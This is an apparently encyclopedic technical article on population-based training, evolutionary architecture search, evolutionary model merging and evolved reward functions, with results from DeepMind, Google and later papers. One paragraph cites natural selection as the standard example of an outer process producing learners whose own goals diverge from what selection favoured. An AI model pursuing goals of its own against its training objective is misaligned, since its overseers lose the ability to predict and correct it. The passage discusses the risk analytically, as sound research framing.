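# Population-based training, evolutionary architecture search and evolutionary model merging

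## An evolutionary loop around a learning loop

Population-based training, evolutionary architecture search and evolutionary model merging are machine learning methods loosely modeled on natural selection. A computer keeps a population of candidate models, scores them, and replaces poor ones with altered copies of good ones. In most of these methods, the candidates also train between rounds of selection, using the ordinary training procedure for neural networks. Selection is the slower, outer loop, each candidate's training is the inner loop, and the two together make up two-level selection.

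Researchers were already using genetic algorithms to design neural networks in 1989. The approach reached modern scale in 2017, when a team at Google Brain evolved image classifiers and another at DeepMind introduced population-based training. In 2020, Google researchers evolved whole learning algorithms, represented as short programs. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI used evolutionary search to merge existing language models.

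### The inner loop

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers in that chain that training can change. A loss function combines the network's errors on a batch of examples into one number. Gradient descent lowers this number in steps. Each step calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, with backpropagation as the standard method, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This requires the loss to be differentiable, which roughly means that it varies smoothly with the weights. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, and training maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a loss.

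Someone has to choose the settings of this procedure beforehand. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, a survey by Yu and Zhu (2020), defines hyperparameters as the parameters that training does not update, and sorts them into those that govern training and those that fix the structure of the network, such as the number of layers. The best-known hyperparameter is the learning rate, which sets the length of each gradient descent step. Learning is slow if the rate is too small and may never converge if it is too large. The best rate also tends to change during training, so practitioners often begin with long steps and shorten them later.

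A network can do well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones, so researchers hold some examples back. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017), from Google Brain, used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. The networks trained on 45,000 of them. Accuracy on another 5,000 gave the validation score, and the last 10,000 formed a test set that neither training nor selection could use. A separate test set matters more here than in ordinary training because the outer loop chooses candidates by their validation scores, so those scores are no longer an unbiased measure of the winners.

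### The outer loop

Whatever the method, the outer loop has roughly these steps:

1. Make a population of candidates, each with its own genotype, which is the part that mutations will alter: a set of hyperparameters, say, or the plan of a network.
2. Let each candidate learn for a while.
3. Give each a score, its fitness.
4. Select a parent. A common rule is tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them.
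5. Copy the parent and change the copy at random.
6. Train and score the child, put it into the population, remove some other member, and go back to step 4.

In the 2017 experiments, the population normally held 1,000 networks, all starting as single layers that classified very badly. Each of 250 computers repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the one with the lower validation accuracy and copied the other. It then made one random change to the copy, such as inserting a layer or altering the learning rate, trained it for 25,600 steps and added it to the population. Each computer worked at its own pace, so there were no generations in the strict sense.

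The mutations are made without regard to whether they will help. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure as "random search plus selection", and the tournament size sets the balance between the two. With a tournament of one, every member of the population is equally likely to be a parent, and the loop becomes a kind of random search. Large tournaments heavily favour the current leaders, which reduces variety.

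### Two objectives, one inside the other

Let θ stand for the weights, h for the genotype, L for the loss and F for fitness. The two loops then solve two problems, and the answer to the first goes into the second:

Inner loop: given h, find the weights θ(h) that minimize L(θ, h).

Outer loop: find the h that maximizes F(θ(h)).

In practice training stops after a fixed number of steps, so θ(h) is whatever weights the candidate has reached by then, and it depends partly on chance as well as on h. The outer loop uses only the candidate's score, so F need not be differentiable or the same as L. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) state both points in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, but add that the two measures should correlate. For example, they trained translation networks by ordinary gradient descent but used the BLEU score as fitness. BLEU rates a translation by its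 overlap with human ones, and gradient descent usually cannot optimize it directly.

The same paper includes a toy example. Fitness is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), so the best weights are both zero, with a score of 1.2. The inner loop has no access to this formula and instead maximizes a stand-in, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), in which h determines how much each weight counts. If both weights start at 0.9 and h is fixed at (1, 0), learning drives θ₀ to zero but leaves θ₁ at 0.9. The stand-in reaches its maximum of 1.2, while fitness reaches only 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. With h at (0, 1), the same thing happens with the weights exchanged. In both cases, the shortfall shows up only in fitness, which the outer loop measures.

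The genotype h can affect different parts of the inner problem. It can include a learning rate, which affects how gradient descent moves, an architecture, which determines which weights exist, or part of the inner objective. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a video game. Each agent had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. The inner loop maximized the expected sum of these rewards, while the outer loop changed the rewards and selected agents by their team's probability of winning.

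*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) also includes the learning rule in the genotype. Each candidate is a program with a part that makes predictions and a part, called Learn, that runs after every training example and can change anything in the program's memory. Learn is empty at the start of the search and does not have to perform gradient descent.

Gradients work well for the inner problem but are harder to use for the outer one. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) discusses a method that uses gradients at both levels. This method requires an inner loop that is differentiable from end to end, and the calculation becomes intractable once the inner loop takes more than a limited number of steps. Discrete choices, such as which operation to put in a layer, have no gradient. An evolutionary loop avoids these restrictions, but each new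 score normally requires a stretch of training.

### What the offspring inherit

Suppose a parent starts with weights θ₀ and finishes training with weights θ₁. Under Lamarckian inheritance, its child starts from θ₁, the weights the parent learned. The term refers to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on traits acquired during life. Under Baldwinian inheritance, the child starts from θ₀, perhaps with mutations, and has to learn everything again, even though the parent was selected for its performance after learning. This term refers to James Mark Baldwin, who in 1896 proposed a way for learning to influence evolution without what was learned being inherited. Fernando and colleagues reserve "Darwinian" for a third arrangement, in which individuals do not learn during their lifetimes.

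Population-based training is close to pure Lamarckism, because the copy keeps its trained weights and only the hyperparameters mutate. The image classifiers of 2017 were Lamarckian as far as the mutations allowed, since a layer kept its trained weights if its shape still matched and otherwise started afresh. Real and colleagues ran one experiment without this inheritance, and it reached 92.2% test accuracy, against an average of 94.1% over five normal runs of the same duration. A simple explanation for the gap is that each child received only 25,600 training steps, too few to train a network fully, so without inherited weights no candidate finished its training. This single run is good evidence that inheritance saves computation, but much weaker evidence that it leads to better architectures.

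The choice also affects what the search produces. A Lamarckian search ends with a trained model whose weights depend on every genotype in its lineage, so the final h alone may not be enough to reproduce it. A Baldwinian search ends with a starting point for learning, which repeated training has already tested, at least if the same genotype survived for several generations. Searches that pass on only an architecture are also Baldwinian in a broad sense, since every child must learn from scratch.

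Evolved merging fits the two-loop scheme least well, because there is no inner gradient loop during the search. Merging combines the weights of several trained networks into one, most simply as a weighted average, λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are now the weights of two different models. The genotype is the merging recipe, which is λ in this simplest case and a longer list of such numbers in general. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) contrasts its method with architecture search on the grounds that a merged model needs no training and can be scored at once. Gradient descent had already trained the source models, one of which derives from a model trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Japanese text. Merging can therefore show how selection acts on a fitness measure, but it offers no direct evidence about selection for the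 ability to learn.

| Method | What mutates | What offspring inherit | What the inner loop does | What fitness measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, Jaderberg and colleagues | Hyperparameters, such as learning rates | Trained weights and hyperparameters | Continues gradient descent from the copied weights | Recent game rewards, translation quality or image quality |
| Capture the Flag agents, Jaderberg and colleagues | Internal rewards and hyperparameters | Trained weights, internal rewards and hyperparameters | Reinforcement learning on the internal rewards | Success in winning matches |
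| Baldwinian meta-learning, Fernando and colleagues | Starting weights and hyperparameters | The same, without anything learned | A short spell of gradient descent on each task | Error after learning, or total reward while learning |
| Image classifiers of 2017, Real and colleagues | Architecture and learning rate | Both, with trained weights where layer shapes match | 25,600 steps of gradient descent | Accuracy on 5,000 validation pictures |
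| Regularized evolution, Real and colleagues | Architecture | Architecture only | Trains a small network anew for 25 passes through the data | Accuracy on validation pictures |
| AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues | Program instructions | The program | Runs the evolved Learn function on each training example | Median validation score over several tasks |
| Evolved merging of weights, Akiba and colleagues | Merging recipe | No single parent: the search shifts a probability distribution towards recipes that scored well | None during the search | Correct answers, written in Japanese, to 1,069 maths problems |

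### Evolution that sets the weights directly

In another tradition, evolution does the training itself. Early work on evolving neural networks often fixed the architecture and mutated only the weights. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a simple genetic algorithm, without gradients, could evolve networks of over four million weights that performed well on Atari games and simulated walking.

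Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, make many copies of a model, add random noise to each copy's weights, score the copies, and move the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Such and colleagues remark that this may count as gradient descent, because the scores give an estimate of the gradient. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune (further train) all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, although most researchers had long believed that the method could not handle very large models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) applies them to pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, and finds that large populations are necessary there. The appeal is again that researchers can choose the score freely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know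 What They Know* (2026) uses the technique with an objective that compares a model's answer to a question with its separate answer about its own knowledge. Standard backpropagation does not handle this comparison across two inputs.

All of these methods have a single level, in which a candidate receives its weights, acts and gets its score without learning in between. Baldwinian searches also mutate weights, but these are starting weights, and the candidate learns before it gets its score. Selection can therefore favour a candidate that performs poorly at first but learns fast over one that starts well but learns slowly.

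This nested structure matters to people who study AI risk because natural selection is their standard example of an outer process that produced learners with goals of their own. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced humans, who want food, company and status for their own sake and often take steps to have fewer children. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes the biological case as nested learning processes, in which evolution across generations shapes the learning an animal does in its lifetime. How far the comparison holds for AI training is disputed, not least because most of that training is gradient descent with no population around it. Population-based training and related methods do have both levels, and their inner objective and fitness measure can be read in the code.

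## Population-based training: copying weights and perturbing hyperparameters

Population-based training (PBT) tunes hyperparameters while the networks train. The best settings change during training, so ideally each of the T training steps would have its own setting, giving a schedule h₁, h₂, …, h_T. The number of possible schedules grows exponentially with T, and people usually settle for a constant or a simple decay. They can choose among these by launching many runs in parallel, as random search does, or by launching a few at a time and using the results to pick the next settings, which takes several times as long. In their 2017 paper, Jaderberg and colleagues instead let parallel runs copy from one another, so the whole search takes no longer than a single run.

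### The five functions

The paper calls each member of the population a worker. A worker has its own weights θ, hyperparameters h and latest score, and it repeats a cycle of five functions:

1. *step* makes one gradient descent update to θ, using the current h.
2. *eval* measures fitness. For game-playing agents this was the mean reward over the last 10 episodes, and for translation it was the BLEU score on a validation set.
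3. *ready* checks whether the worker has trained for long enough since its last change. The agents had to play for 1 to 10 million steps, and the translation networks had to train for 2,000.
4. *exploit* compares the worker with others and may overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
5. *explore* alters the copied hyperparameters at random, and training continues from the copied weights.

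Jaderberg and colleagues used two main rules for *exploit*. In the first, a worker picks another at random and compares their last 10 episode rewards using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than random scatter would explain. The worker copies the other only if the other's average is higher and the difference passes the test. In the second, called truncation selection, a worker in the bottom 20% of the population copies a random member of the top 20%.

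The *explore* step usually multiplied each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, so a copied learning rate of 0.001 became 0.0012 or 0.0008. It could instead draw a new value from the original range. One increase and one decrease leave a hyperparameter 4% below its starting value, so these factors tend to lower values slightly even without selection. Some later studies used 1.25 and 0.8, which cancel out.

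Workers run at their own pace and need only a shared store of weights, hyperparameters and scores. Each copy has a single parent, so lineages can die out but never merge. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for an Atari run and an image-generation run. In each run, all the final networks descended from a single initial network, although several large branches had survived for a long time.

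### The toy example in numbers

In the toy example from the previous section, fitness is 1.2 − (a² + b²), where a and b now stand for the two weights. Jaderberg and colleagues had one worker train only a and the other only b. A worker that trains only one weight stops at a fitness of 0.39. Under PBT, the weaker worker copies the stronger one's weights every four steps and slightly perturbs its own direction of training.

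Suppose each step shrinks the weight being trained by 10%. After four steps, the workers are at (0.59, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.59), and both score 0.04. The second worker then copies the first and keeps training b. At step 8 it reaches (0.59, 0.59) and scores 0.50, which is more than either worker could reach alone. The first worker has meanwhile moved to (0.39, 0.9) and scores 0.24, so it now copies the second. The best score rises to 0.70 at step 12 and 0.90 at step 16, and continues towards 1.2.

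This calculation includes no perturbation. Copying is enough because the surviving weights alternate between two training objectives, each of which removes the error that the other leaves. Jaderberg and colleagues ran the example with copying and perturbation switched off in turn, and likewise found that copying produced most of the improvement while perturbation added a little. But the calculation assumes that a worker keeps its own h when it copies weights. If it also copied h, as in the full algorithm, both workers would train the same weight, and only a perturbation could restart training of the other weight.

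### Results against random search

The game experiments compared PBT with random search, using the same number of workers and training steps. Scores are averages for the best agent in each population, as a percentage of human performance. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D mazes and memory tasks, 40 workers reached 106% with PBT and 93% with random search. On four Atari games, 80 workers reached 181%, against 147%. The gain was smaller on six StarCraft II exercises, where 30 workers reached 39%, against 36%. On individual DeepMind Lab levels, PBT scored higher on 12 of the 15, tied on one and did slightly worse on two.

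For English-to-German translation, PBT with 32 workers raised the test BLEU score from 22.30 to 22.65. The original hand-tuned settings, trained for the same number of steps, scored 21.23. PBT's learning-rate schedule was much like the hand-tuned one. It started small, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed roughly exponentially. The schedule it found for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was stranger. The dropout rate rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and then slowly climbed again. Few people would try such a schedule by hand, though this alone does not show that its shape helped.

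### What copying and tuning each contribute

On real tasks, it is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from copying weights and how much from changing hyperparameters. Jaderberg and colleagues ran two reduced versions of PBT on four DeepMind Lab levels, with 20 workers each. In one, workers copied and perturbed hyperparameters but kept their own weights. In the other, they copied weights but kept their own hyperparameters.

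| DeepMind Lab level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match memory task | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe, colour version | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT did best on three of the four levels. Copying weights alone beat random search on two levels and lost on two, while tuning hyperparameters alone lost on three. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so the small differences mean little, but a fall from 77.4 to 44.2 is hard to attribute to noise. One plausible explanation is that a hyperparameter setting's score depends on the weights it has been training, so the same setting may work badly for weights with a different history.

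Copying weights also lets other agents benefit from one agent's luck. In reinforcement learning, two agents with identical settings can perform very differently because one happened to find a useful behaviour early. PBT copies that agent's weights to others, so PBT would keep some of its advantage over random search even if the hyperparameters made no difference.

In another test, Jaderberg and colleagues took the hyperparameters that PBT had reached by the end of training and held them fixed for a whole training run. Full PBT did better, and they concluded that its strength lies in adapting hyperparameters during training. This comparison rather favors PBT, because a learning rate suited to the end of training is usually too low for the start. Training a new network on the entire schedule is a fairer way to separate the effect of the schedule from that of copying weights. Dalibard and Jaderberg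 (2021) did this with image classifiers in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. The new network reached 71.7% test accuracy, against 70.9% for the network that PBT had trained directly, though the replay used slightly more training data. The schedule seems to account for the whole result, at least for that task.

Population size also matters. PBT did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games with 10 workers, but better on all four with 20. Larger populations usually improved results further, with diminishing returns. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the poor results of small populations to PBT being greedy, because it keeps copying the current leaders and a small population soon has no alternatives left.

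### Cutting the learning rate too early

That greed is PBT's main weakness, and it is clearest with the learning rate. A high rate lets the weights travel far but keeps them jumping around any good region they reach. A lower rate lets them settle, which improves the score at once. A worker that cuts its rate early therefore wins the next comparison, and others copy the low rate. Workers with higher rates might have ended up with better networks, but selection removes them first. Recovery is also difficult, because raising the rate again lowers the score at first.

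Dalibard and Jaderberg measured the damage on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training pictures. They ran PBT with 50 workers, let it control only the learning rate, and measured fitness on 10,000 held-out pictures. PBT began cutting the rate almost immediately. A new network trained on the resulting schedule reached 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule. The hand-tuned schedule holds the rate constant after a short warm-up, then divides it by ten three times, first at the 30th pass through the data. Random search with 50 workers chose only that schedule's overall scale.

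PBT also did worse on its own fitness measure, with a best validation accuracy of 75.8%, against 80.5% for the hand-tuned schedule. So the measure was reasonable, but the researchers applied it too early. The outer loop selected for accuracy at the next comparison, which was a poor guide to accuracy at the end of training.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the workers into sub-populations with different fitness measures. In the simplest version there are two, a child and a parent, along with some extra workers called evaluators. The child runs ordinary PBT and soon settles on low learning rates. The parent works as follows:

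1. An evaluator copies the weights of a parent member and the hyperparameters of the best child member.
2. It trains with this combination and records how its accuracy rises.
3. The parent member's fitness depends on how fast that curve rises compared with the curves of other parent members, over stretches that begin at similar accuracy.
4. If the evaluator improves significantly faster than the child member whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that child member takes over the evaluator's weights.

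A parent member can therefore have high fitness despite a mediocre current score if its weights will improve quickly once the learning rate falls. The final network trains first under the parent's high rates and then under the child's low ones. Adding sub-populations lengthens this sequence. The method depends on Dalibard and Jaderberg's explicit assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish better.

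On ImageNet, FIRE PBT with 50 workers found schedules that reached 76.5% accuracy, almost matching the hand-tuned schedule with no prior information about its shape. The two-level version, with 22 workers, reached 76.0%. On two simulated walking tasks, FIRE PBT learned faster than PBT and random search and reached higher final scores. None of the later work discussed here independently confirms these results. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) left out FIRE PBT because the method had no public code and the ImageNet experiment required too much compute to repeat.

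### Slower selection and restarts

Doulazmi and colleagues investigated whether PBT's greediness comes from how often it performs selection. They trained populations of 32 agents to control simulated bodies in Brax, a fast physics simulator, with selection after every million steps. At 50 million steps, PBT and random search were roughly level. At a billion, random search led on four of the five tasks. On Walker2D, a two-legged walker, PBT led at 50 million steps, scoring 3,822 to random search's 3,309. By a billion steps, PBT had only reached 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005.

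They also ran PBT with every hyperparameter fixed, so that workers only copied weights. On some tasks this still did worse than independent runs, so bad learning rates cannot be the whole problem. Repeated copying makes the population too uniform, and it gets stuck around one mediocre solution. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however, copying alone beat independent runs, and also tuning the hyperparameters made PBT perform worse.

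MF-PBT runs four sub-populations of eight agents each, which perform selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A faster group can copy both weights and hyperparameters from a better agent in a slower group. A slower group copies only the weights from a faster one, so it can't inherit a learning rate that was lowered too early. After a billion steps, MF-PBT led on all five tasks and scored 9,545 on Walker2D. Slower selection also helped on its own. Most single populations with the longer intervals beat random search, but the best interval differed between tasks.

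Other variants replace the random perturbations. Population-Based Bandits (PB2), from 2020, fits a statistical model of how past changes in score depended on the hyperparameters and the stage of training, and uses it to choose the next settings. Its successor BG-PBT, from 2022, can also search over architectures, and from time to time it restarts the population by training new networks to imitate the old ones. However, choosing better settings does not fix PBT's greediness. PB2 matched or beat PBT on most of the Brax tasks but still fell behind random search in the long run. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PB2, which was designed for populations of around eight, but it suggests that crude perturbation is not why PBT falls behind.

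Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, report that their earlier comparison found no PBT variant that consistently beat the rest. Results depended heavily on the interval between selections, a hyperparameter of PBT itself that papers tend to set without explanation. Their new method starts with frequent selection and restarts with a longer interval whenever progress stalls. At a restart, half the networks keep a shrunken, noisy copy of the old weights and the other half start afresh. A statistical model picks new hyperparameters for half the population, scoring each earlier starting setting by the best result any of its descendants reached. On eight tasks, with a budget of eight full training runs, the method on average matched or beat five earlier variants and random search.

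### Use in training language models

PBT is still used mainly for reinforcement learning in simulators. DeepMind used it to train the StarCraft II agent that reached grandmaster level in 2019, and *EvoRL* (Zheng et al., 2025) describes software that runs it with 128 agents on graphics processors. It has been used much less on language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as one of the first systematic studies, applies PBT to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a common way to train models to reason after pretraining. Each population had eight copies of a Qwen3.5 model with 4 or 9 billion parameters, and each copy trained on four graphics processors for 66 to 90 hours.

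Validation scores are noisy in this setting, and some hyperparameter settings make training steps far slower. Xu and colleagues therefore compared workers after equal running time and made copying rarer. Only workers in the bottom quarter could change. If a worker was slightly behind the leader, it kept its weights and mutated its hyperparameters. If it was far behind, it copied a stronger worker's weights, randomly mixed the two workers' hyperparameters and then mutated the result.

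The table compares PBT with eight independent runs that used the same hand-tuned hyperparameters. The last two columns show results for the member of each group with the best validation score. All figures are percentages on test tasks for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Average, independent | Average, PBT | Best on validation, independent | Best on validation, PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
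| Enigmata (puzzles) | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron (science, maths, code) | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal (use of apps) | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

PBT raised the average on every test, partly because it replaces bad runs with copies of good ones. But a developer who needs only one model can train eight and keep the best, and for that purpose the last two columns matter more. In those columns, PBT tied on Enigmata, made clear gains on Nemotron and the normal AppWorld test, and lost on the harder AppWorld test. The Nemotron gain shrinks against a stronger baseline of eight independent runs with varied hyperparameters, in effect a small random search. The model selected from those runs scored 60.0%, and the one from a second PBT run with another random seed scored 60.1%.

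The case for PBT is much stronger when the initial hyperparameters are bad. Xu and colleagues repeated the Enigmata experiment with a learning rate that was too high and several other poor choices. The independent runs improved at first and then collapsed, averaging 40.9% near the end of training. Copying without mutation kept the average at 70.1%, and full PBT reached 76.4%. With the hand-tuned settings, copying alone did as well as the full method. As in the toy example, most of the benefit came from copying, and mutation helped when the initial hyperparameters were bad.

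The outer loop could also change the sampling temperature used in evaluation, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and so raise the score without improving the weights. When Xu and colleagues fixed the temperature, the Nemotron average was 58.6%, against 60.6% and 59.8% in the two ordinary PBT runs, so the temperature explains little of the lead over independent training. Early greed was not obvious either, since the learning rate in the Enigmata run with tuned settings rose before it fell. But on Brax the damage from greed became clear only in runs many times longer than usual, and Xu and colleagues did not extend their runs that far.

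## Agents whose reward functions were evolved

Population-based training can mutate an agent's reward function as well as the settings of gradient descent. The outer loop then determines what the inner loop trains the agent to seek, much as natural selection presumably shaped hunger, pleasure and pain in animals that learn. The Capture the Flag agents that Jaderberg and colleagues trained at DeepMind are the clearest engineered example.

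The agents played a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map, and the team that captures more flags wins. A player captures a flag by carrying it from the opponents' base to their own, where their own flag must be in place. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base.

An agent makes 4,500 decisions in a game. If its only reward comes at the end, for winning, it gets very little information about which decisions helped, and agents trained this way learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues gave agents more frequent feedback through internal rewards for 13 kinds of game event.

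### The two objectives

An agent's policy, π, is its way of choosing actions. Let wᵢ be its internal reward for event i, and let φ stand for its other hyperparameters. The two loops then solve these problems:

Inner loop: given w and φ, find the policy π that maximizes E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(t)].

Outer loop: find the w and φ that maximize P(the team of π(w, φ) wins).

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if event i happens at step t and 0 otherwise. E is an average over maps, teammates and opponents, and the outer loop's probability covers the same variety of games. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so later rewards count for less.

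This discounting gives distant rewards little weight in the inner objective. At 15 decisions per second, a reward 10 seconds away counts 22% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away about 0.01% as much. The internal reward also does not depend on the score, so a capture earns the same amount whether the team is level or ten flags ahead. Only the outer loop measures success over the whole game.

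The table shows the sign of each internal reward, along with the points that the original game awards.

| Event | Sign of internal reward | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Picking up the flag, returning the flag, or tagging an opponent without it | + | 1 each |
| Teammate picks up or returns the flag | + | 0 |
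| Being tagged, with or without the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up, return or capture the flag | − | 0 |

Jaderberg and colleagues set the sign of each event's reward by hand and drew the starting sizes at random between 0.1 and 10. The usual mutation factors of 1.2 and 0.8 are positive, so the outer loop could change how much each event counted but could never turn a reward into a penalty.

### Selection by winning

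The population had 30 agents, and each played about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play. Teammates and opponents came from the same population and usually had similar skill. Elo ratings computed from the results estimated how often two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another.

The weaker agent copied the stronger one if the gap between them was large enough. The paper gives the condition as a win probability below 70%, but two evenly matched agents would both meet it. The intended rule was probably that the stronger agent's chance of winning had to exceed 70%. Each copied internal reward and hyperparameter then had a 5% chance of mutating, and the agent had to play 1,000 games before it could mutate again.

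Two reduced versions of the agent help isolate the effect of the evolved rewards. Both used population-based training and the same simplified network, but one used evolved rewards and the other used the fixed Quake points. In a test without opponents, pairs with evolved rewards scored an average of 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for pairs with fixed points. The full agent, whose network also worked at two time scales, scored 37.

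Evolution may not account for all of the rise from 14 to 23. The Quake points give nothing for seven of the 13 events and include no penalties, so the evolved version also started with a richer reward. A control with fixed random weights of the same signs would have been useful, but the ablations did not include one.

The full agents played against 40 people with experience of first-person games. Teams of two agents captured, on average, 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. In a separate study, two professional games testers practised for 12 hours against a fixed pair of agents, but won only 25% of games on new maps and drew 6.3%. The testers learned to win consistently on one fixed map by studying and avoiding the agents' preferred routes. The agents had faster reactions and better aim than the humans, but kept a higher win rate even when the researchers reduced the agents' tagging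 accuracy to about the human level.

### How the internal rewards changed

The paper shows how three of the 13 weights changed during training. The agents' internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. The agents also defended their home base more often towards the end, which fits the larger penalty.

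A doubling by itself is weak evidence of selection. With at most one round of mutation per 1,000 games, a lineage could go through about 450 rounds, and each weight would change in about 22 of them. That many random steps of 20% could easily double or halve a weight. Weights can also spread just because their agent has a good network, since offspring copy both. Testing whether the final weights were better than the early ones would require training new agents on each set and comparing their win rates.

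### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Researchers were searching for reward functions well before this. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward for a given learner. Take a set of candidate reward functions and a distribution of environments. For each candidate r, the learner spends a lifetime in a randomly chosen environment and learns from r. A fitness function F then scores its life history h. The optimal reward is

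r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)].

One candidate reward function rewards the agent directly for fitness. If fitness is the number of meals eaten, for example, the agent gets a reward for each meal. The optimal reward function does at least as well as this one and may do better.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the time steps on which the agent was not hungry, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions by exhaustive search, without an evolutionary algorithm. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and the best penalty was small, at 0.04. Some other reward functions gave so much reward for relieving thirst that the agent drank often but ate too little.

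In a second experiment, the food was in boxes, and in one version no food appeared during the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function in that version made opening a box more attractive than leaving it shut. Agents learned to open boxes before there was any food in them, and could eat as soon as it appeared.

The difference was much larger in a third experiment, from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. An agent searched for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and could see the worm only when it got there. After each meal, a new worm appeared at one of the other two ends. The agent planned its route with a learned model that used only the current observation to predict what would happen next. That was too little information, so the model predicted food in places where the agent had eaten before. The table gives the average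 number of worms eaten in a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions the agent had not taken recently in the same state. An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck. The second reward kept it exploring, although novelty itself did not increase fitness.

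This argument depends on the learner's limits. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with enough time, adequate perception and a learning method that reaches the best policy would not need the extra reward. They also distinguish their optimal rewards from shaping rewards in the strict sense, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. A shaping reward loses its influence as learning continues, so it could not keep the worm-eating agent exploring. The Capture the Flag rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. They helped agents that could not learn from winning alone, but they could also favor a policy that wins less often.

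Evolution is one way to search for a reward function. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) used an evolutionary method, while *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusted the reward by gradient ascent during the agent's lifetime.

More recent theoretical work addresses where rewards should come from when no engineer supplies them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) discusses homeostatic theories, in which reward comes from keeping bodily variables within safe limits, but adds that evolution is still needed to explain the limits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers combining existing general-purpose rewards, since each fails in its own way and some may compensate for the failures of others. The worm experiment suggests that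 a universal reward will be hard to find, because the best reward in that experiment made up for a particular flaw in the agent's model.

### Selecting for cooperation

When several agents share an environment, a reward function that helps the group may harm the agent that has it. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied this in two five-player games. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which grow only if someone leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick them too quickly destroy the supply.

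Each agent's total reward was its own reward from the game plus an internal reward. A tiny neural network calculated the internal reward from what all five players had recently earned, so an agent could gain or lose when others did well. In an outer loop, population-based training with 50 agents evolved this network's weights. Mutation added or subtracted 0.1, so, unlike in Capture the Flag, it could change a weight's sign.

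Wang and colleagues varied who played together and how selection scored the reward networks:

| Reward network | Choice of players | Fitness of the reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | Total score near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent | Random | That agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Agents of similar cooperativeness | That agent's own score | High scores in both games |
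| Shared by all five players | Random | The group's total score | High scores in both games |

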